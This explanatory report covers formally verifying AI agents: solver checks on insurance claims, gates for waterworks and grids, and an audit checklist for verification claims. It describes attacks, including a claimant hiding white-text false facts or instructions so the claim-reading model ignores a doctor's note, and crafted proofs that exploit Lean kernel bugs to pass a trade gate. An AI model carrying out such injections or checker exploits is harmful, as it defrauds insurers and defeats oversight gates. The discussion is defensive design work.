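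| No | No | Undetermined: the facts or rules contradict each other, so a person decides |

Nora's claim is undetermined. The solver's two examples differ only in whether Ines is a relative, so that is the question to ask Nora. If she says Ines is her sister, the solver can prove that the claim is covered. If she says Ines is a cousin, and the contract doesn't count cousins as relatives, it can prove that the claim is excluded.

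The last row matters because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Suppose the model records both that Ines is Nora's sister and that she isn't a relative, while the contract defines every sister as a relative. No situation satisfies all three statements, so the solver can't find one in which the claim isn't covered. A system that runs only ATA's check would treat the claim as covered and pay it.

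For this to work, the model that reads the letter must be able to record "unknown". If it writes `relative = false` whenever a letter doesn't mention a relationship, the solver will prove that Nora's claim is excluded. An insurer could reduce this risk by rejecting any fact that defeats a claim unless the record links that fact to a specific sentence or document.

In 26.5% of the errors made by Pokharel and colleagues' system, no rule applied to the procedure, and the third outcome would have sent those cases to a person. In the other 73.5%, a rule applied but had the wrong logic, usually because the model had overlooked an attribute while writing it. Asking a solver two questions can't reveal that kind of error, so the insurer still needs experts to read the rules.

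### Injected instructions and false facts

Peer and Stabinger say ATA has "inherent immunity to prompt injection attacks", in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document. They base this on the system's design and report no test with attacks. The model that reads a claim can only fill in conditions from a fixed list, and the prover can only return "valid" or "invalid", so a hidden instruction can't add a rule or make the system do something else. They concede that an attacker could alter the facts.

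A dishonest customer can get an invalid claim approved just by supplying false facts. Suppose Tom cancelled his trip because a friend was ill, but he hides the line "The sick person is the policyholder's brother" in white text in his letter. If the model records this as a fact, the prover will produce a valid proof that the insurer owes Tom money. VeriGuard had the same weakness when a misleading line could change the amount that its verified function received.

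Tom doesn't need a hidden instruction when his letter is the only source for a fact, because he could simply lie and call his friend a brother. A hidden instruction helps him more when other documents contradict him. For example, it might make the model ignore a doctor's note showing that the illness began before he booked the trip, and so defeat a check that an ordinary lie wouldn't.

The design does limit the damage Tom can do. He can't rewrite the contract, affect other customers' claims or get more than the payout formula allows. An insurer should also protect the facts by taking dates and premiums from its own database, asking the doctor or airline directly for documents, and recording where each fact came from. A rule could then require that at least one fact behind every large payment come from a source the customer can't edit.

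### Words that no solver can settle

Insurance contracts contain many words that, like "careless", have no exact test.

"Reasonable" is the most common example. A travel policy may require customers to take reasonable care of their luggage, and whether Nora did so depends on the station, the time of day and how long she looked away. A translator can write "luggage left for more than five minutes", but that adds a contract term the customer never agreed to.

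Some criteria for "medically necessary" are exact enough for a program to check. The fertility plan that Kant and colleagues studied, for example, sets a numerical limit for a hormone level. But whether a treatment suits a particular patient depends on her history and on what her doctor has already tried. Pokharel and colleagues use attributes that describe only the procedure, such as whether it is surgery, so their rules can show that a plan covers a kind of operation but not that a particular patient needs it.

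Whether a customer is credible or has committed fraud depends on the evidence. In the hospital policy that Kant and colleagues translated, misrepresentation by the customer cancels the cover. Their list of facts includes `claim_misrepresentation_occurred`, and whoever enters the claim has to supply the answer. The program can establish what follows from that answer, but not whether the customer lied.

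Good faith is even harder to verify because it concerns how the insurer behaves. An insurer could search every file for a technical reason to deny the claim, and each decision might still satisfy the contract. Parts of the duty can be written as rules, such as answering by a deadline or giving reasons for a denial, but a trace of the agent's actions doesn't show the motive behind them.

The practical solution is to give each such word its own condition, which only a named person can set. A proof can then cover how the system uses that person's judgement. For example, it can show that the system never denies a claim as medically unnecessary unless that person has recorded that finding. American law increasingly requires something similar.

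### US rules on automated denials

Most of these laws concern health insurance. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) counted six states that required a doctor or other qualified professional to review a claim before an insurer could reject it. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) listed seven more laws on insurers' use of AI.

States word their human-review requirements differently. Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" deny care as medically unnecessary, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Arizona's law requires an "individual review" and "independent medical judgment", as Arcand (2025) reported for Fox News. Indiana also restricts downcoding, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed. According to Mondaq's *state legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health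 insurance decisions*, an insurer there can't use an automated process alone to downcode on medical grounds unless a person has first reviewed the patient's record.

A gate can enforce the central requirement. For a denial of claim c on medical grounds, the rule is

¬deny(c) **W** clinician_denied(c)

The condition has to be that a licensed clinician decided to deny this claim. If it required only that a clinician review the claim, the agent could deny care she had just approved.

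But a signature doesn't show that the doctor thought about the case. A doctor who signs a denial every ten seconds satisfies the formula, and PYMNTS, a payments news site, notes that many state bills don't specify how thorough the review must be. Washington's law, in force since June 2026, goes further and requires the reviewer to evaluate the specific clinical issues, according to National Law Review. A gate could check that the reviewer opened the file, but it couldn't check that she understood it.

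Regulators therefore also look at statistics. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of state regulators, has drafted a set of questions for examining insurers' use of AI. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the questions cover whether human reviewers are qualified, whether they have real authority to reverse a decision, and how often they do so. If reviewers overturn none of 50,000 proposed denials, either the agent is extremely accurate or the reviewers aren't checking its decisions. Maryland now requires insurers to report their adverse decisions every quarter, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, and its commissioner can investigate a sharp rise.

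The state laws have two large gaps. KFF points out that the laws don't necessarily cover denials that involve no medical judgement, such as a finding that the plan excludes a type of care. Those are the denials a coverage solver would issue, so in many states an insurer could automate them without a human reviewer. KFF also says that federal law would probably override state AI rules for employers' self-insured plans, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override many of the remaining state laws.

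For other kinds of insurance, the main guidance is a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in 2023. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin covers claims handling. The NAIC expects AI-supported decisions to comply with existing insurance law, but the bulletin doesn't require proof.

Version 7.0 of the NAIC's questions, which regulators planned to consider for adoption in November 2026, could leave a system like ATA unexamined. It allows examiners to exclude rule-based and deterministic models on the grounds that insurers' rate filings already provide enough oversight. ATA's prover is deterministic, but a language model supplies its facts, and a rate filing wouldn't normally show how an insurer reads claims. An examiner who excluded the whole system because of its prover would miss the language model, which probably makes many of the mistakes.

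### Can non-discrimination be a property?

Alabama's new law requires health insurers to certify every year that their AI doesn't discriminate against groups of subscribers, according to Holland & Knight (2026). To prove that, an insurer would first have to define it. The simplest definition is that a customer's group makes no difference to the decision. For all facts f and all groups g and h,

decision(f, g) = decision(f, h)

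A solver can check that a claimant's group does not affect the coverage decision by comparing two copies of the coverage rules, given the same facts but different groups. If the rules never mention the group, the property holds trivially.

That is also why it proves so little. KFF describes an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. It greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, because they had less access to care and so less had been spent on their care. Such an algorithm can satisfy the formula, because it doesn't need to receive a patient's race and past cost is one of the facts f.

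Another definition compares results and requires insurers to deny the same share of claims in each group. Whether they do depends on the population of customers, so nobody can prove it from the rules alone. This requirement can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid in the first group and 800 in the second. A perfectly accurate system denies 100 claims in the first group and 200 in the second. To equalise the denials, it would have to reject valid claims or pay invalid ones.

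One could instead require equal error rates, meaning that the insurer wrongly denies the same share of valid claims in each group. A system that decides every claim correctly passes this test. But an insurer can measure the rate only if it knows which claims were valid, and there may be no sign that a denial was wrong if the customer never appeals.

Regulators haven't settled on one definition either. Before the NAIC adopted its bulletin, a committee considered replacing the word "bias" with "unfair discrimination" or "statistical bias", according to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023). The committee kept "bias", although trade groups said the word doesn't meet the industry's legal standard. Version 7.0 of the NAIC's questions drops one that industry groups had opposed, about testing for "proxy relationships" such as the link between cost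 and race.

An agent with fair rules can also treat customers unfairly if it misreads their claims. Peer and Stabinger warn that the model that extracts facts can be biased, and that their design doesn't solve this. If the model misses the word "sister" more often in letters from people writing in a second language, the agent will reject more of their valid claims under the same rules.

An insurer can test for this by writing pairs of letters that report the same events and differ only in the customer's name or the fluency of the English, then comparing the extracted facts. It should also compare how often each group's claims end up undetermined, because customers with undetermined claims wait longer for their money even if a person eventually pays them.

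## Verifying an agent that operates critical infrastructure

When a payment gate blocks a call, the money stays where it is, but the water level in a waterworks tank keeps changing even while the gate checks a call. A proof about a gate at a waterworks therefore needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the plant changes, both on its own and in response to the agent.

The payment proof needed very little of this. It showed that the company's records stay safe after every call the gate allows, and the gate's own code determines what those records contain. No program determines the water level in a tank, so somebody has to write down how fast the water can rise, and the proof applies only to that description. Dantas and colleagues count inaccurate formal models among the weak points of agent verification in general, but a model of a physical plant can be inaccurate in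 many more ways.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an agent at a small waterworks fills a tank when electricity is cheap. It can ask to open or close the inlet valve. The world model consists of five numbers:

```
depth of the tank                  5.0 m
fastest rise while filling         0.5 m per minute
time between checks                1 minute
time the valve needs to close      1 minute
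largest error of the level sensor  0.1 m
```

The gate checks the level once a minute and either allows filling or closes the valve. Once it allows filling, water can flow in for a minute before the next check and for another minute while the valve closes. The true level may also be 0.1 m higher than the reading. The highest reading at which the gate can allow filling is therefore

5.0 − 0.5 × (1 + 1) − 0.1 = 3.9 m

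To prove that the tank never overflows, we need an invariant. This one works: at every check, either the valve is shut and the level is at most 5.0 m, or the valve is open and the level is at most 4.5 m. Requiring only that the level is at most 5.0 m isn't strong enough, because a tank at 4.9 m with an open valve will overflow whatever the gate does next.

```
start:                      the valve is shut and level ≤ 5.0
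gate allows filling:        reading ≤ 3.9, so level ≤ 4.0, and ≤ 4.5 at the next check
gate refuses, valve open:   level ≤ 4.5, and ≤ 5.0 when the valve has closed
gate refuses, valve shut:   the level does not rise
```

This covers every sequence of requests the agent could make, including a request to fill at every check.

### A valve that takes three minutes

Now suppose that wear has slowed the valve, so it takes three minutes to close. The gate allows filling at a reading of 3.9 m, when the true level is 4.0 m. A minute later it orders the valve to close, but water keeps coming in for three more minutes:

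4.0 + 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 6.0 m

The tank is only 5.0 m deep, so it overflows. The proof is still valid because every line follows from the five numbers, but one of those numbers is wrong, and rechecking the proof would not reveal the error.

Faulty sensors can also make the model wrong. In December 2005, a petrol tank at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, overflowed after its level gauge stuck and a separate high-level switch failed, and the vapour exploded. A gate that relied on the stuck gauge would have kept allowing the tank to fill.

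One remedy is to use pessimistic numbers. If the waterworks assumes that the valve takes three minutes to close, the gate must stop filling at 2.9 m, and the agent loses the use of another metre of the tank. A company can also check its assumptions as the plant runs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on proofs of this kind. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), its May 2026 thesis, proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model. At the waterworks, the gate could time each closure of the valve and lower the limit if the valve slows down. But the first slow closure could cause the flood, so operators should also test the valve regularly while the tank is low.

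### Safe sets and barrier certificates

For larger plants, engineers start with a safe set, which contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong. For the tank, these are the states with a level of at most 5.0 m. Some of them are already lost, like the tank at 4.9 m with an open valve. The gate therefore has to keep the plant in a smaller set C with this property:

for every state in C, some action keeps the next state in C, whatever the plant does within the limits of the model

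A barrier certificate is one way to prove that the plant stays in such a set. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state. B must be zero or less in every starting state and greater than zero in every unsafe state, and no permitted step may take it from zero or less to above zero. If someone finds such a function, the plant can never reach an unsafe state. For the tank, we can use

B = level + 0.5 × (minutes of inflow left if the gate orders a stop now) − 5.0

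B is how far above the rim the water could still get. In each minute that the valve is closing, the level rises by at most 0.5 m and the time left falls by one minute, so B doesn't increase. While the gate allows filling, the time left stays at one minute, so B can rise by 0.5 m a minute. The gate should therefore allow another minute of filling only if B will still be at most zero at the end of it. That requires a true level of at most 4.0 m, or a reading of at most 3.9 m, as before.

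With the certificate, a verifier can check one step instead of searching through all possible futures. Finding B is much harder when a plant has hundreds of variables. Ammann suggests having AI search for certificates, including ones that are neural networks, because checking a certificate is far easier than finding it.

A gate can slow the inflow gradually as the tank fills, instead of stopping everything at the last moment. It could limit the rise per minute to a fifth of the space left in the tank, which allows at most 0.4 m a minute when the water is at 3.0 m and 0.1 m a minute at 4.5 m. If the valve responded instantly, the level would approach 5.0 m without passing it. Engineers call a function that yields this kind of limit a control barrier function.

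*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of this method on an F-16 fighter jet. A human pilot flew the aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands on purpose. The system carried out safe commands unchanged and gradually blended unsafe ones with a backup manoeuvre. It enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and the area where the aircraft could fly. The proof concerns a simplified model of the aircraft's motion, so the test flights are the evidence that the model was close enough to the real jet. The method doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands.

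### The Simplex design

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex design, in which a complex controller that nobody can verify runs the plant most of the time. A simple, verified controller takes over when the plant is about to enter a state where the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

At the waterworks, the agent is the complex controller and can use price forecasts, weather reports and anything else that helps. The simple controller only closes the valve, and the switch between the two controllers uses the 3.9 m limit. The proof covers the simple controller, the switch and the world model, but not the agent. Ammann describes the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup controller as a goal for work on physical systems.

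The arrangement fails if the agent can reprogram the backup or change its limit. A shared sensor is also a weakness, because a false reading would mislead both the agent and the backup. The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If it returned control at exactly 3.9 m, small waves could make it switch back and forth, so engineers might choose 3.5 m.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

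Closing the valve is safe only as far as flooding is concerned. Suppose the town can lower the tank by up to 0.2 m a minute, and firefighters need at least 1.0 m of water in it. The valve also takes a minute to open. By the same reasoning as before, filling must begin before the reading falls below

1.0 + 0.2 × (1 + 1) + 0.1 = 1.5 m

The gate now has three rules:

```
reading above 3.9 m:          keep the valve closed
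reading from 1.5 to 3.9 m:    do what the agent asks
reading below 1.5 m:          open the valve, even if the agent hasn't asked
```

A gate that can only refuse calls can't enforce the last rule. A gate that can open the valve itself still depends on the pump and its power supply for water, so the world model has to include both. If the pump fails and there is no spare, no command will keep the tank above 1.0 m.

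The rules can also contradict each other. If the valve took five minutes to open or close, the gate would have to keep it closed above 1.9 m and open below 2.3 m. At a reading of 2.1 m it would have to do both. A solver could detect this conflict before anyone built the plant, and the company would need a faster valve or a bigger tank to resolve it.

Power grids have no resting state, because a change in demand can make a safe configuration unsafe. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each with a limit of 100 MW. In the afternoon the city uses 180 MW, so each line carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each. By evening demand has risen to 210 MW and each line carries 70 MW, still below the limit. But if one line fails now, the other two must carry 105 MW each. When protective equipment disconnects one of them, the last line must carry all 210 MW.

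Operators usually require a grid to withstand the loss of any single component, which defines a better safe set than "no line is over its limit". A grid can stop meeting this requirement without anyone acting, so refusing an agent's request to start a generator at six in the evening could be the dangerous choice.

### Neural networks for power grids

Grid operators regularly need to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without exceeding the limits on voltages, lines and generators. This problem, AC optimal power flow, is slow to solve exactly. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to approximate the solution for four standard test grids, then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the networks' worst-case errors.

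| Buses | Generators | Loads | Total normal load | Neurons in each of 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 7 | 42 | 1,250 MW | 75 or 100 |
| 118 | 54 | 99 | 4,242 MW | 75 or 100 |
| 300 | 69 | 193 | 23,847 MW | 100 or 150 |
| 793 | 88 | 503 | 13,218 MW | 100 or 250 |

The smaller networks predict generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. This method was 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the original problem. The larger networks predict the voltage at every bus, so they don't need that program and were at least 6,780 times as fast. With the larger networks, the verifier can also check line currents and every voltage, but the predicted supply doesn't exactly match demand. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the whole grid.

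The team added the worst violation that a quick verifier couldn't rule out to the penalty each network was trained to minimise. After training, they ran the full verifier repeatedly to narrow in on the smallest bound it could prove. Each run checked one possible bound, such as whether a voltage could ever exceed its limit by more than 0.2. When the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last bound it had proved, so the final bounds are sound but may be too pessimistic.

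The paper's verification of "all operational constraints" puts a bound on how badly the networks can break each limit. It proves that they never break a limit only where that bound is zero, which is what an operator would want. For the smaller networks, the new training reduced the worst violation of generator power limits by at least 55%. Generator voltages could exceed their limits by at most 0.1 of the nominal voltage on any grid, and by 0.0 on the 118-bus grid. Operators often have to keep voltages within 5% or 10% of nominal, so a possible overshoot of another 10% is not very reassuring.

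The guarantee covers loads between 60% and 100% of normal on a grid whose lines all match the model. It would not cover a heatwave that pushed demand to 105% or a storm that took down a line. Within that range, the proofs cover every combination of loads, including rare ones that 5,000 test cases missed. An agent could use such a neural network for quick suggestions and leave the final check to a conventional power-flow program.

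### Controller code and plans

An agent can also write a control program for the plant instead of operating the plant itself. Most industrial plants use programmable logic controllers, small computers that repeatedly read the sensors, calculate and set the outputs. This regular cycle suits model checking. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used its model checker PLCverif in production since 2019. Engineers there can state requirements by choosing ready-made patterns instead of writing formulas.

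A model checker can check code written by an agent just as it checks code written by an engineer. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih et al., 2024) had language models write controller programs and gave the models error messages from a compiler and a model checker. The share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%, and newer models probably do better. Having an agent write a plant's control program seems safer than letting it operate the valves itself, because engineers can check the program before they load it and the program doesn't change afterward.

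Another approach is to check a plan before a machine carries it out. In *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026), a language model translated constraints into logic, and a person confirmed the translation. The model then wrote a plan, and a verifier checked the whole plan. One task required a driver to visit cities C and D before G. The first plan went to G without visiting D, so the verifier rejected it and returned the reason, and the model's second plan was correct.

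The tests used 50 block-stacking puzzles with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 route-planning problems with 7 to 15 cities. Explaining the error helped GPT-4o more than only telling it that the plan was invalid. Splitting hard tasks into smaller ones also helped, although the number of solved puzzles still fell as the number of blocks grew. A robot arm also carried out a verified plan for stacking blocks.

Xu and colleagues describe checking a whole plan in advance as "end-to-end assurance" for systems such as robots and industrial automation. That claim is too strong, because in their model a block stays exactly where the robot puts it and nothing changes between steps. In a real plant, a tank keeps filling while the agent rewrites its plan. The check is still useful for plants, as it is for payments.

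Tests with connected devices are even less informative about safety so far. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) describes a system in which a language model controls devices and a solver checks its rules. The system was more reliable than the model alone, especially on tasks with several devices or a required order. But most of the test tasks had no safety constraints, so the only evidence that the solver enforces them is a single worked example.

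The largest potential use for grid agents may be in homes. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, aimed to develop agents for the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain will connect to its grid over the next decade. One central program couldn't schedule that many devices. The team says grid operators haven't adopted AI for this work because AI lacks safety guarantees.

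### Official guidance

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance explicitly covers AI agents, language models and other machine learning.

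The agencies advise operators to understand the risks, use AI only where there is a good reason, test it, keep people responsible for safety, and be able to run the plant when the AI fails. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions in critical infrastructure. This is consistent with the Simplex design and with the current edition of IEC 61508, which doesn't permit AI in safety functions.

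The guidance relies on governance, testing and human oversight, and doesn't require formal proof. A person can approve tomorrow's pumping schedule but can't approve every grid change that needs a response within seconds. For those changes, the operator has to rely on automatic protection with limits worked out in advance.

### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

The tank proof is a small example of what David Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach requires a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that an AI system meets the specification in that model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) calls this kind of proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

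One reason to formally verify an agent that operates critical infrastructure is that tests can't cover every situation it might face. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) argues that powerful AI could find and exploit situations beyond human experience, so no test set would contain them. Even Go programs that play far better than any human turned out to have surprising weaknesses. A proof can cover situations that nobody has imagined, as long as the world model allows for them.

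The model can also set bounds on what the world does instead of predicting it exactly. The tank proof assumes that the level rises by at most 0.5 m a minute, so it covers the many different pumps and weather conditions for which that is true. Where hard limits aren't available, the specification can use probabilities. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

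Finally, engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and AI can write many of the proofs. If the cost of proofs keeps falling, their rarity in plants today is a poor guide to what will be possible in ten years.

### The objections

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library used by about a million developers, and was speaking for himself, not his employer. His main objection is that a world model does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer engineers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

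The slow valve supports him. The proof took a few lines, and the important question was whether the valve really closes in a minute.

He also objects to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Scientists don't know what all human DNA does, let alone how every new sequence would affect a body. He doesn't think people could avoid the problem by building only verified tools instead of capable agents, because somebody would soon ask a tool for the best next action and put the request in a loop, which would turn the tool into an agent.

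Other critics point out that self-driving cars and drones don't come with proofs that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the current state of the world. A buyer would also need repeated physical inspections to confirm that the machine is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no hidden faults.

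### Why a plant is easier than a body

Defenders can partly answer this objection by settling for a weaker guarantee. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine won't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require a model of the human body, but the guarantee wouldn't cover new pathogens.

An infrastructure plant is easier to model than the human body or a national economy, because people designed it and can describe it with a few numbers. They chose its tanks, pumps and valves, and they can measure each one, replace it or add a spare. If they doubt that a valve closes in a minute, they can time it.

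This reply seems right for tanks and many other machines. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies, since somebody has to justify the numbers, but this is possible at a waterworks. Power grids are harder. Engineers know the equations for electric current very well, but demand depends on weather, prices and what millions of people decide to do at the same time. An attacker could also send false sensor readings, and then even an excellent model would start from the wrong state.

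The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the world a proof has to describe. Proving that the tank will not overflow takes a small model that engineers can test, but proving that the agent will not harm the town would require modeling water quality, fires, hospitals and everything else the agent could affect. No current method comes close to doing that.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

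ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test the optimistic view. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Teams would then demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains why the agency cancelled the machine-learning part of this plan. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills without special funding. Ammann, his successor, writes that the £18 million for the machine-learning work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

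The work on physical systems shrank too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped its planned second round of funding for it and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, but let the first-round projects finish. The team on one of these projects, about supplying medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tried to break each system. The programme ends in late 2027.

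ARIA has produced models, tools and studies, but apparently no demonstration of a formally verified AI agent running a power grid or waterworks. The lack of a demonstration isn't evidence that such verification is impossible, because ARIA changed course for other reasons, but it leaves the idea largely untested at the scale of a real plant.

The new direction could still help infrastructure. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use instead of dedicated wires. At the waterworks, the firewall could help stop an outsider from altering the water-level readings sent to the gate, but the operators would still have to time the valve.

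## Judging a claim that an agent has been verified

A vendor that calls its invoice agent "formally verified" could mean that a solver once checked a single rule, or that the gate between the agent and the bank provably enforces the customer's whole payment policy. An auditor, buyer or regulator can find out which by asking seven questions. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

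### Seven questions

1. Which component does the proof cover? For an agent that makes payments, the most useful answer is the gate.
2. Which property did the vendor prove? "Secure" isn't a property. The buyer should get the exact statement, in symbols and in English, and try to think of a bad system that satisfies it.
3. What does the proof assume? The vendor should supply a list of assumptions and a command that reruns the whole proof.
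4. Who checked the specification against the policy? It should be someone other than the person or model that wrote it, and they should be able to show mistakes they found.
5. Can any action bypass the gate? If the agent can read the password for the bank's interface, it can pay without asking the gate. A tester should try this.
6. Where does the gate get its facts? For each one, the vendor should name everybody and everything that can change the record.
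7. What voids the proof? A good answer lists the exact versions of the gate, the specification and the tools that the proof covers. "Nothing" is a bad answer.

The second question is easy to skip when a theorem sounds impressive. AI agents recently rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in the theorem prover Lean. One of the main theorems about the result, lean-zip, applies to any data below a size limit:

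decompress(compress(data)) = data

In a presentation, Lean (2026) summarised the work as having "proved the code correct", but the theorem doesn't establish that the new library makes files smaller. A program that returns every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The library does compress files, and it passed zlib's test suite.

### Where verified software has failed

The third question is about the trusted base, and there is good evidence about which parts of it go wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. It found 16 bugs, even though all three systems had machine-checked proofs.

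| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the clients | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing in it ruled out carrying out a duplicated request twice |
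| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The last row is impressive because the team spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, and mature systems without proofs have many of them. The faulty parts were mostly small, typically a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that focuses on those edges and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

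For an invoice agent, the edges are the code that receives the tool call, reads the approvals database and sends the payment. In one of the 16 bugs, a client could put a line break and a second command inside an ordinary request, and the server then gave wrong answers to later requests. A supplier's name containing a line break might cause the same problem in a gate that passes its records as plain text.

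Faults found in 2026 have been in similar places. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked lean-zip with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if its contents were listed as several exabytes of data. This fault was in the code that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. The runtime could reserve about 23 bytes of memory and then read far more data into it.

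Sometimes the fault is in the proof checker itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after receiving a bug report, according to its postmortem, as skybrian quotes it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, release notes from Lean (2026) described three more bugs that let users prove false statements, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. A researcher at OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models.

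All three September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect a vendor's honest proof about its own gate. They matter much more when the agent supplies the proofs. In Rashie's design for trading agents, for example, a trade goes ahead if Lean accepts a proof that the trade follows the rules. An attacker who controlled the agent could submit a proof built to exploit the checker. Running a second, independently written checker helps, but one of the September bugs also affected nanoda, a popular alternative. A single proof can also exploit different bugs in two checkers at once, according to the July notes from Lean (2026). This is another reason to have the gate do the arithmetic itself for simple limits.

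An auditor can also use Lean's `#print axioms` command to list the assumptions behind a theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a false proof that exploits a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. For that proof, the command listed an extra assumption, which meant that the proof depended on the compiler.

### Proofs that nobody ran

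A vendor may also describe as complete a proof that its software never checks. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) examined libcrux, a cryptographic library. One supporting lemma was that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. A checker would have rejected this, but the library's default settings accepted the proofs in that file unchecked. The project's status page still listed the file as verified for correctness.

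The same review found two errors in the library's specification. In one, the specification turned a zero into 832, when the encryption standard requires it to stay zero. The running code was correct, and nobody had noticed the mismatch because the proof linking the code to the specification was also switched off. Symbolic Software was in a bitter public dispute with CE Labs when it published the review, so its description of the company's motives deserves some caution, but anyone can check the files and lines it cites.

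A buyer should have an outsider rerun the complete proof and list every statement that the tools accepted without proof. The outsider should also look for places where two programs interpret the same data. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for solver output. Independent reviewers found defects that the agents' own tests had missed, including one that allowed a spurious proof because two trusted components read the same text differently. A gate and a bank could likewise interpret "3.800" differently, because it means 3.8 in New York and 3,800 in Berlin.

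### What AWS's 99% means

Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS service, translates a company's policy into logical rules and uses a solver to test whether a chatbot's answer follows from them. In August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Most readers would take this to mean that the service recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers.

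The announcement doesn't define the figure. The closest published measurement is in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS. They took 563 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 377 were correct, and ran the service on each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The service approved 179 answers, of which 169 were correct and 10 were incorrect.

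| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that weren't wrong approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Approved answers that were correct | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Correct answers that the service approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
| Decisions that were right | (169 + 548)/1,689 | about 42% |

An and colleagues call the first measure "soundness", and it is the only one in the table above 99%. The remaining 0.6% is the 10 wrong approvals divided by all decisions, including the 1,510 in which the service approved nothing. A service that never approved an answer would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that abstaining raises the score and report the 14.9% alongside it.

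A company that acts only on approved answers needs the second row, where about one approval in 18 was wrong. That figure depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes, and a third of the answers in the test were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and the service had behaved the same way, about one approval in 160 would have been wrong.

The solver probably made none of these errors. Language models translated both the policies and the answers, and nobody checked the translated policies by hand. The service required three translations of each answer to agree, which reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. Three language models that judged each answer directly, and also had to agree, approved 30 wrong answers and 366 correct ones.

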